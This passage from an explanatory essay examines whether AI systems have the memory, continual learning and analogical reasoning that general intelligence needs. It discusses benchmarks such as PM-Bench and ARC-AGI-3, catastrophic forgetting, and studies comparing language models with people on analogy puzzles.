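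Without the records, the best model got 14.1 percent of the answerable questions right. That figure is low partly because the researchers had filtered out questions that models could already answer. With the records, the strongest standard search method averaged 48.5 percent over the whole test. The best system, a coding agent that could open and search the records as files, averaged 72.5 percent. Wu and colleagues compare the systems only with one another. A fair comparison with people would be hard to arrange, because someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than 5,000 hours to read the longest set of records.

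The coding agent can clearly retrieve information from far outside any context window. But the records come from other agents' work, so the system is like a new employee with excellent access to a predecessor's diary. The test shows that it can store and find experience, which is most of what episodic memory requires, but not that it keeps a usable record of its own experience.

Forgetting the right things is harder. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a correct answer has to combine information from several conversations without using memories that later conversations have made invalid. Keeping every memory does not prevent a system from using invalid ones, and may make that mistake more likely.

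Acting on a memory without a prompt seems to be harder still. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory in older people and patients. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it picks an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its 81 tasks is due. A task might be to take asthma medicine at nine in the evening or to book an appointment when a slot opens online. The agent can't see the clock or the email unless it checks them, and some plans change during the week.

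The score has to penalise an agent that does everything all the time, as well as one that does nothing. Liu and Gabriel use

score = 2*C* / (2*C* + *W* + *M*)

where *C* is the number of due tasks that the agent carries out, *W* is the number of actions that it takes when they aren't due, and *M* is the number of due tasks that it misses. An agent that carried out 60 of the 81 tasks on time, missed 21 and acted wrongly 20 times would score 120/161, or about 75 percent.

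The best of eight setups, which let the agent switch on a periodic reminder to check for changes, averaged 65.1 percent across eight models. Several small models pulled that average down; GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 percent. The same setup succeeded half the time on the seven tasks that required the agent to hear about something on one day and do it on a later one. A running to-do list raised the overall average from 60.0 to 62.8 percent but lowered success on these cross-day tasks from 44.6 to 37.5 percent. That drop is only four fewer successes across all eight models, so it may be chance, but a list evidently doesn't solve the problem. When a task depended on checking something other than the clock, no setup succeeded more than 16.7 percent of the time.

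Liu and Gabriel didn't test people, who aren't very reliable at this either. They cite a 1984 estimate that failures of prospective memory make up roughly half of everyday forgetting. *TriggerBench* points to the same weakness in models, whose ability to step in unasked drops sharply at input lengths where they still recall nearly everything when asked.

None of these tests follows the rules of Hendrycks and colleagues closely enough to replace their score of zero. That score still holds for a model with fixed weights and no memory store in a new session, and it would also hold for a better model of the same design. It no longer fits a whole system that includes a memory store.

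### Does the notebook belong to the mind?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that something outside a person's head can be part of that person's memory. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so if she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, he believed it before he opened the notebook.

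"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he nearly always has it, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there. More tentatively, the paper adds that he must have accepted the information at some point and written it down for that reason. A store that a harness attaches to every conversation, searches without being told to, and fills from the system's own past meets these conditions about as well as the notebook does. The internet doesn't, because most of its content doesn't come from the system's past.

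Burnell and colleagues, who would test the whole system, reach a similar position without a philosophical argument. They regard the division between short-term and long-term memory as a fact about brains that may not apply to machines. They would judge a memory by how much it holds, for how long and how accurately. They don't settle how to keep a memory test from becoming a search test when the AI can use tools, but they want the human comparison group, at a minimum, to have the same tools. That would mean giving people the notebook too.

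Hendrycks and colleagues object more strongly. They call retrieval from a store a "contortion", a strength that covers for a missing ability, and argue that it hides the lack of a memory built from experience. One reason to agree with them is that experience changes people even when they aren't recalling it. Someone who has burned a hand on a pan is careful with the next one without recalling the burn. A passage in a store has no effect until the software retrieves it, and even then the model has to infer why it is relevant. The need to search isn't a good reason to agree with them, because people also search their memories and sometimes fail to find a name they know.

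Wu and colleagues have some evidence on this last step. They gave a coding agent only the records that contained the answer, so it had very little to search. It correctly answered 98.6 percent of the questions about what a page looked like, but only 51.7 percent of those in which an inexperienced worker sends a screenshot of a problem that the records could explain. Having the right records was often not enough for the second kind of question, though this could be a failure of reasoning rather than memory.

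Some psychologists, following Endel Tulving, would also say that episodic memory means reliving an event, which no note can provide. But the definition here concerns only what a system can report and use, so a store of the system's own experience should count. Excluding it would judge a machine by where it keeps its memories, which we don't do with Otto and his notebook. A tester should still report results with and without the store, because a reader who sees only one set could easily misunderstand what the system can do.

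### A candidate minimum

A complete but weak mind could forget a great deal. A reasonable minimum would still include all five kinds of memory, at a low standard:

- keep a short list in mind and update it during a task
- know ordinary facts about the world, and use the newer fact when two conflict
- say what happened at a few unremarkable events, with whom and in what order, and recognise when a tester asks about one that never took place
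- carry out a simple procedure that someone taught it earlier
- act on a few intentions on a later day without a prompt, and leave alone any that someone has cancelled

For everything after the first item, the information should be new to the system, and the test should be in a new session after a week's worth of other experience. A delay of minutes would be too short, since Molaison could retain information for 15 minutes by rehearsing it. A delay of months would be too strict for a weak mind. A typical seven-year-old can remember something for a week, at least if it is as memorable as a birthday party.

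The system may use a store, as long as it decides for itself what to write there and when to read it, and the store contains only its own experience. To pass, the system should do clearly better than the same system with its store wiped, and its performance should decline gradually as the events become older or more numerous. Current agents would probably have the most trouble with the last item on the list, because they often fail to act on things they can recall when asked.

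## What must it be able to learn after training?

To learn from its mistakes, a system has to change what it does, because it can keep a perfect record of them and still repeat them. A language model might change its behavior in three ways.

An AI system can learn in three ways. Its original training sets its weights. In-context learning lets it adapt to examples or instructions in the context window. Continual learning means gaining and keeping new knowledge and skills while in use, without losing old ones. This definition doesn't specify where the system keeps what it learns, so either saved notes or changed weights might qualify.

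Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning an AGI should be capable of: forming concepts, associating things that occur together, learning from reward and punishment, learning by watching others, learning a skill through practice, and learning language. A complete mind would need to keep learning in most of these ways after its developer released it.

### A month of corrections

Suppose a company hires a clerk to check suppliers' invoices and sets up an AI agent to do the same work. For a month, a manager corrects both. On the first day, they each pay a supplier twice because the supplier sent a reminder that looked like a new invoice, and the manager explains how to spot a reminder. Other corrections are harder to put into words. When an invoice is slightly above the agreed price, the manager sometimes lets it go and sometimes rings the supplier, but can't give a rule for deciding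 between them.

By the end of the month, the clerk recognises reminders at a glance and has a fair sense of when to ring, even with suppliers she has never dealt with. The agent's gains depend on how it learns.

With only its original training, the agent is as likely to pay a reminder on the last day as on the first, because it has learned nothing in between.

With in-context learning, an agent improves over the course of a conversation. A correction made in the morning still applies in the afternoon, and after a dozen examples the agent may even start to predict when the manager will call. But when a new conversation starts the next day, the agent has lost what it learned in the previous one.

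If a harness saves notes, the agent can keep the advice about reminders, because it fits in a sentence, but not the sense of when to ring. The agent could save every case, but each time it would have to find the relevant ones and work out again what they had in common.

If the company trains the model further on the month's corrections, the new skill goes into the weights, so the agent doesn't have to look them up. It might then judge an unfamiliar supplier's invoice much as the clerk does. It might also become worse at something nobody was checking, such as writing a polite email.

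The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that a good external memory would take a system a long way if it already had all the skills it needed, but that continual learning also requires it to generalise from its experiences and adapt to a changing world. The invoice example suggests that storing experiences and generalising from them are harder to separate than this. An agent that consults twenty old cases before judging a new one is generalising from experience, though it has to repeat the work each time.

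### Why new training damages old skills

To train a network, software compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Many weights contribute to more than one ability, so a change that helps the network process invoices may damage another ability. The calculation doesn't measure this damage because it covers only the examples in use at that moment. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

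A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs. The old lesson is that the output should be 2 when both inputs are 1, and the model has learned this with both weights at 1. The new lesson is that the output should be 3 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. Only *w*₁ affects that answer, so training raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ alone. The model now gets the new lesson right, but its answer to the old one has gone from 2 to 4.

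The model could have satisfied both lessons with *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1, but training on the new lesson alone does not lower *w*₂.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They taught a small network 17 sums that involved adding one, then 17 that involved adding two. The network learned the new sums easily, but it began getting the old ones wrong almost as soon as training on the new ones started. Children learn sums in much the same order without forgetting the earlier ones in this way.

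A language model's original training largely avoids the problem by mixing subjects together, so that French grammar and organic chemistry appear throughout. Experience on the job isn't mixed like this, and the agent sees a month of invoices with no chemistry.

### Protecting the old skills

The simplest remedy is to replay old data alongside the new. If the two-weight model alternates between its lessons, it settles on 3 and −1 and gets both right. But replay requires the old data or a good substitute, and a company that rents a model from its developer usually has neither. Replay also adds computation to each new lesson.

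Another approach restricts which weights can change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a well-known version in 2017, which trains the model to minimise

error on the new task + *λ* Σ *Fᵢ*(*wᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

where *oᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the old task, *wᵢ* is its value now, *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old task depends on it, and *λ* sets how strongly to protect old skills. Changing a weight that matters for the old task adds a large penalty, while changing an unimportant one costs almost nothing. The weakness of this method is that protected weights accumulate, and eventually the model has little freedom left to learn anything.

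In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues restrict the changes much further. Their model contains a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for any one input. When it learns new facts, training changes only the slots it uses unusually heavily for those facts. The model's score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89 percent after ordinary training on new facts, by 71 percent with a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, and by 11 percent with the memory slots. The model learned about the same amount of new knowledge with each method. The experiment tested only the learning of facts, though, and a skill such as judging invoices may not fit as neatly into a few slots.

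A third remedy comes from the brain. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that people avoid catastrophic forgetting by having two learning systems. The hippocampus, part of which Henry Molaison's surgeon removed, records new experiences quickly. It then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly, so it can fit them in with what it already stores. An AI agent could similarly save each day's corrections as notes and gradually train its weights on them, mixed with older material.

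Herd's plan in *Real AGI* has some of the same parts. Besides keeping a store of past events, he would continue training the weights on examples from the agent's work and on user feedback. He describes all of this as straightforward. Catastrophic forgetting is a good reason to doubt that, because even if the training loop is easy to build, keeping the model's other abilities intact through thousands of rounds of training is much harder.

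Other researchers have tried updating weights during use. In Google's Titans design, first published at the end of 2024, a small network inside the model changes its own weights as it reads, and changes them more when the text is surprising. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, a model reads a passage, writes notes on it, and trains on the notes. It then correctly answered 47.0 percent of questions about the passages without seeing them again, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passages alone. But when it trained on one passage after another, its performance on questions about the earlier ones declined.

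*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a January 2026 paper by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, uses in-context learning to update a model's weights. One copy of the model is given a worked example in its context window and acts as the teacher. Another copy attempts the task without the example, and training brings its answers closer to the teacher's. The model learned several skills in a row this way and forgot much less than it did with ordinary training on examples. This is still far less demanding than learning from a month in an office, where the corrections are messier and some contradict each other.

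### The argument that frozen skills aren't general intelligence

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the practical case for learning after training in his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent a lot of time trying to use language models for jobs such as tidying up interview transcripts. They did these passably, but he couldn't coach them as he would an employee. He argued that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures, and find small improvements as they practise.

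Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by correspondence. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. No student will learn the instrument from the notes, however good they become.

In another essay that December, Patel pointed out that AI companies were spending heavily to train particular office skills into their models, which he argued would be a waste of money if those models were about to learn on the job. The argument is weaker than it looks, because employers also prefer to hire people who already know how to use a spreadsheet. But it does show how much of a job is specific to one workplace, and nobody will build a training course for each company's invoices.

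The AI researcher François Chollet had given the theoretical case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, not as the skills themselves. Leaving out some details, his measure for each task is

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks. A system gets little credit for a skill that its designers built in, or for one that it learned from enormous amounts of practice. For example, DeepMind said in 2019 that each version of AlphaStar, which beat professionals at the video game StarCraft II, had played for up to 200 years of game time. The professionals had managed with a few years.

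Patel and Chollet are asking for different things, although people often cite them together. Patel wants improvements that last, while Chollet wants them to come quickly. A system that mastered any new job within hours and forgot it overnight would do well on Chollet's measure, but Patel couldn't use it as an employee.

Molaison's amnesia didn't make his intelligence narrow, so it would also be odd to say that a system has no general intelligence because it can't keep what it learns in context. The claim that frozen skills aren't general intelligence is right about a system that can't learn at all in use, but too strong for one that learns well in context. A system that learns this way could still be an incomplete mind, by any list of requirements that includes keeping what it learns.

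The main reply to Patel is that in-context learning with stored notes may be enough. His comparison with saxophone students is slightly unfair, because a model that reads its notes has already learned many related skills in training. It is more like an experienced clarinettist reading advice about the saxophone. Its notes can also include working programs, so a model that writes a program to check for duplicate invoices can use it again next month. The reply is less convincing for skills that depend on judgement or fine perception, because people find these hard to write down.

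### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks meant to measure the gap between AI and human learning. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no instructions. The foundation's paper on it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), calls each game an environment.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

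The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so the games depend only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and bouncing. They also tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 that the foundation guards more closely for its competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used it only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the environments, it means that every game can be solved by somebody on a first attempt, though a typical person wouldn't finish them all.

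The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level it is

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI takes and *h* is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An AI that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and an AI can earn only a small bonus for beating the human figure. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count.

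At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. The leading models seemed barely able to learn an unfamiliar game.

### What the harness carried over

The models struggled partly because they couldn't retain what they had worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, the official harness was discarding its private reasoning after each action. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 frames at most.

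OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from turn to turn and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced about a sixth as much output. From the foundation's gameplay records, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent, which suggests that people don't find these games trivial.

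According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup for its official scores, without any company's special settings, to compare models fairly. A standard setup is the right choice for that comparison, but it can give a poor idea of how well a model learns in the product people use.

ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter.

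The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase for models released only months apart.

Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That setting would have left little extra reasoning to preserve, so preserving it probably doesn't fully explain the higher scores. Better handling of the game's history may matter just as much.

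Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels when run at its maximum reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a statement published by OpenAI that the model's efficiency in learning to deal with new environments was a step change.

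These results are strong evidence for the reply to Patel, at least over short periods. Nothing suggests that Astra's weights changed during a game, so whatever it learned was in its context. It wrote itself compact notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, listing where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code, it wrote small programs for particular games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way and later added others for combat and moving patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so this doesn't compare Astra with people, but it shows a model turning experience into something it could reuse.

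The gap between the two harnesses also gives Patel some support. With notes alone, even a model that writes very good notes lost more than a third of its score, so the notes left out something useful from the model's history.

### What the games leave out

The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes. Each player tried a game once, and the next game had different rules, so players didn't need to remember what they had learned for as long as a week. A system could score 100 percent even if it forgot everything it had learned as soon as each game ended.

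The games also don't test learning from a teacher, from watching someone else, or from ordinary language, the ways the clerk learned most of her job. Their rules are fixed and their goals definite. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's score doesn't make it an AGI.

The score also covers only part of Chollet's measure, because it counts the experience a player gets in the new game but not what the player already knew. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, and the model would need fewer actions in a new one because it had done much of its learning beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this risk and says that the foundation tries to discount results from systems designed for the benchmark. People also have a lifetime of experience with games and objects, so it isn't obvious how to make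 the comparison fair.

Two systems with the same score may also learn differently. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 and compared them with AI agents. Both people and agents often tested hypotheses, but people more often explored without a definite one in mind.

It would be easy to extend the benchmark to cover retention. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied memory in the 1880s, measured how much less effort it took him to relearn something than to learn it the first time. The same calculation would work here:

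savings = (first attempt − second attempt) / first attempt

A player who needed 200 actions the first time and 80 a week later would have savings of 60 percent, compared with around zero for a model that kept nothing between sessions.

### How much learning is enough?

A weak mind can learn slowly, but it has to learn several kinds of things from no more experience than a person might actually get. The amounts in the table are a judgement, made with a patient teacher and a seven-year-old in mind. The material should be new to the system and suitable for a beginner.

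| What the system learns | Experience allowed | What it should do a week later |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Two or three corrections | Follow the rule in new cases without a reminder |
| A judgement that nobody can put into a rule | About 50 examples with the right answers | Judge new examples clearly better than it did at the start |
| A procedure | A few demonstrations and some practice | Carry it out with fewer mistakes than on its first try |
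| An unfamiliar game or tool | An hour of exploring without instructions | Use it with clearly fewer actions than on first contact |

The conditions are the same as for memory: a week of other work, a new session, and no help from stored notes or programs except those the system wrote itself.

Passing each row once isn't quite enough, because learning also has to accumulate. If a manager corrects the system's work on one job for a month, it should do better in the fourth week than in the first, including on cases unlike the corrected ones. A tester should also check a sample of its old abilities before and after the month, to make sure that learning to judge invoices, for example, hasn't replaced its ability to write a polite email.

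## Must it reason by analogy, and how can that be tested?

The clerk who learned to spot suppliers' reminders moves to the team that pays staff expenses. In her first week, an employee submits a hotel bill for the second time, with a clearer photograph of the receipt, and she checks whether the company has already paid it. The expense form looks nothing like an invoice, but she has noticed that it repeats the earlier form's request for money, just as a reminder repeats an invoice's.

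Analogy means carrying relations, not surface features, from one situation to another.

### From the solar system to the atom

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner published an influential account of analogy called structure mapping. One of her examples is the old comparison between an atom and the solar system. Someone who knows about planets and hears this comparison has to decide which facts about the solar system also apply to the atom.

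In Gentner's account, people draw an analogy by keeping relations, which connect two or more things, and dropping attributes, which describe only one. When they compare the solar system to an atom, they match the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron, then apply the relations between the sun and the planet to the nucleus and the electron. The sun is also yellow, hot and enormous, but these are attributes, so nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.

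| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| The sun is more massive than a planet | The nucleus is more massive than an electron |
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | Nothing carries over |

The last row is also a relation, so something else must explain why people don't carry it over. Gentner proposes that they prefer relations that belong to a connected system. For example, the sun's attraction and its greater mass together cause the planet to revolve around it. "Cause" is a relation between relations, which psychologists call a higher-order relation. Here it connects attraction, mass and revolution into a system that doesn't include temperature.

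The mapping also lets people work out things they didn't know. A student who has learned only that the nucleus attracts the electron and outweighs it can infer that the electron orbits the nucleus. Physicists gave up the idea of planet-like orbits in the 1920s, so a system can reason by analogy and still get the wrong answer.

### When abc becomes abd

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented analogy puzzles that use only a few letters, such as "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" He and Melanie Mitchell, then his student, wrote a program called Copycat to solve them.

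Most people say ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Other rules fit the example equally well. "Replace the last letter with d" gives ijd, and "replace every c with d" leaves ijk unchanged. The usual rule carries over the relation "comes next", while the other two carry over the letter d itself.

The usual rule fails for xyz because nothing comes after z. Hofstadter and Mitchell's alphabet isn't circular, so the solver can't go back to a and answer xya. A more satisfying answer is wyz. The string abc starts at the first letter of the alphabet and runs forwards, while xyz, read from right to left, starts at the last letter and runs backwards. If a matches z, then c matches x and "next" matches "previous", so x becomes w. The solver has to redescribe xyz before the mapping works, and psychologists call this re-representation.

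These puzzles have no strictly correct answers, so a score on them partly measures agreement with whoever chose the answer key.

### Why require it?

In a 2001 essay, Hofstadter called analogy the core of cognition. On his view, even calling an unfamiliar object a chair means matching it with chairs from the past. If he's right, every mind uses analogy, but so does any system that recognises chairs, so the requirement would exclude almost nothing. The requirement is more useful if it means the narrower ability Gentner described, matching relations between situations that look different.

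The better argument for requiring reasoning by analogy is that people use it to solve unfamiliar problems. In a classic puzzle, a doctor wants to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. People rarely think of the solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave some people a story to read before the puzzle, about a general who can't send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he sends small groups down many roads. Those who had read it were more likely to solve the doctor's problem. A mind that could never do this would have to solve every problem that looked new from scratch.

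The CHC-based list covers analogy only through induction, or finding the rule behind some examples. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 seven, but that domain also includes deduction, planning and theory of mind, so the scores are little evidence of how well either model reasons by analogy. Treating analogy as induction is reasonable for a letter puzzle, which supplies both things to compare, but it misses a large part of what the clerk did, which was to think of invoices without being told to.

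### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023) that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the analogy problems tested. They gave four kinds of problem to the model and to groups of 40 to 57 students, without training either on the tasks. One new kind was a grid of digits with a missing entry. If the rows are 2 5 6, then 5 6 2, then 6 2 and a blank, the answer is 5, because every row and column contains the same three digits.

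GPT-3 did better than the average student on the grids and on letter strings. On letter strings, its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, so if the students had got half of them right, GPT-3 would have got about 64 percent. The types of letter puzzle that were harder for the students were mostly harder for GPT-3 too. The students did clearly better on stories, where the solver had to choose which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. When the two stories had different characters and settings from the third, GPT-3 wasn't reliably better than chance.

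The critics suspected that the model had seen similar puzzles in training. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had proposed checking this kind of suspicion with counterfactual tasks, which keep the reasoning the same but change the conditions. A model with a general method should do about as well as before, while one that depends on familiar conditions should do worse. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied the idea to letter strings by shuffling the alphabet. For example, if b and u swap places, rst becomes rsb, because b now follows t. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all their puzzle types.

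Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell made the same criticism in early 2024 and later that year reported a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. About 260 people each tried 14 letter puzzles, which used the normal alphabet, an alphabet with between 2 and 20 letters out of place, or symbols instead of letters. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4 percent right, GPT-3 48.8 percent and GPT-4 45.2 percent. People did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the usual one, but the models did worse, especially with symbols. Everyone did badly on the hardest puzzles, where people got 26.0 percent right and GPT-4 got 19.5 percent.

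Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit grids and the stories.

| Change to the test | People, before and after | GPT-4, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank moved from the corner of the grid | 71.5% → 77.1% | 81.0% → 47.7% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 71.5% → 70.4% | 81.0% → 79.2% |
| Correct story listed second instead of first | 78% → 78% | 100% → 72% |
| Correct story reworded | 78% → 70% | 86% → 72% |

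Moving the blank produced the most damaging result, because the puzzle was otherwise the same and GPT-4 could say where the blank was. Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference, which is hard to explain if the model was only repeating familiar digit patterns. The story results are weaker evidence, since there were only 18 stories.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already replied to the first criticisms in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position, and language models count badly. They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to find the positions. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as well as the people they tested. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly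 worse.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter to see which letter follows it. They're right, and GPT-4 had named the next letter correctly every time they checked. Webb and colleagues' comparison also changed two things at once. They told GPT-4 to give only its answer when it worked without code, but with code it usually reasoned in writing first, so some of the improvement may have come from the writing. Webb and colleagues are still right, though, that a model can fail an analogy puzzle because of some other weakness.

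Children are the more relevant comparison for a weak mind. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), children and adults easily adapted to unfamiliar alphabets when solving simple letter puzzles, but the language models didn't.

None of these studies tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Those models have changed the scores a great deal.

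### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in François Chollet's 2019 Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Unlike the later ARC-AGI-3 games, these puzzles supply examples and don't require exploration.

In the 2024 competition, the best entry solved about 54 percent of the private puzzles. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on a different private set with little reasoning and 88 percent with more. The average person scored 64 percent on a somewhat easier public set. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in September OpenAI reported 98.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

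The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with harder puzzles that at least two people had solved. Leading models scored in the low single digits. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 percent.

Scoring well on new grid puzzles doesn't settle whether the models reason by analogy. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has spent the past two years studying what rules the models use to get those scores.

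### Intended rules and shortcuts

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easy puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside" and "above". They asked the models to give the rule as well as the finished grid. They then judged each rule by hand, calling it "intended" if it used the concept the puzzle was about and "unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way.

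One puzzle shows a strip of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. The models received the colours as numbers. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and gave the correct answer.

A new strip could distinguish the rule "take the middle number" from the rule "take the second smallest number." Both rules give 5 for the strip 3, 5, 8, but for 5, 3, 8 the first gives 3 and the second still gives 5.

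When the puzzles came as text, o3 got 77.1 percent of the grids right, compared with 73.0 percent for people, who saw pictures. But the best models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did, so accuracy overstated the models' ability to abstract in text. When the models saw pictures, o3 got only 5.6 percent of the grids right, or 29.2 percent if it could run code. Here accuracy understated the models' ability, because many of o3's wrong grids came from misjudging the size of the picture, and a substantial share of the models' rules were still the intended ones.

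The comparison with people isn't quite fair. A person looking at red and blue squares can't take the shortcut of sorting them by number, and the group had people's rules only for the puzzles those people solved. An unintended rule counts as a failure of analogy when it gives the wrong answer on a new case that the intended rule would handle. Otherwise, it might reflect a useful concept that the machine has and people don't.

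Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models could use a rule in other ways once they had found it. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to do five things in separate sessions:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new examples follow it
- make up an example
- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

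The five models they tested got 63 to 89 percent of the ordinary answers right, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the group wrote, the models passed all five tests on 1 to 8 percent.

These totals sound worse than they are. A system that passed each test 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). By the same arithmetic, a total of 1 to 8 percent corresponds to passing each test about 40 to 60 percent of the time. The group reports this baseline alongside its results. There is also no human score to compare with. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle in the ordinary way, and the group kept it if at least one succeeded. Most people would fail the first test because they can't program.

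More tellingly, the models often contradicted their own rules. Some wrote a program that captured the rule and then, in a fresh session, misjudged examples that the program would have sorted correctly. People are inconsistent too, but someone who has just explained that the answer is the middle colour will rarely accept a strip where it isn't. The models had to find the rule again in each session, though, so part of the inconsistency may come from luck in finding it. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 puzzles in both.

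### What would count as evidence?

A system can solve an analogy puzzle by using a shortcut, or fail it because it counts or sees poorly. Adding more puzzles of the same kind won't fix either problem, because the same shortcut will keep working and the same weakness will keep causing errors.

Changing the materials gives better evidence. If a system solves a puzzle with letters, the tester can give it the same puzzle with symbols, pictures or people in a story, and then a puzzle on which the likely shortcuts give a different answer. A fall in the score is informative only if the tester also checks that the system can handle the new materials, for example by asking which symbol comes next. Otherwise, as in the earlier dispute, the fall might reflect trouble with counting rather than with analogy. The tester also has to give people the changed version, in case it is harder for them too.

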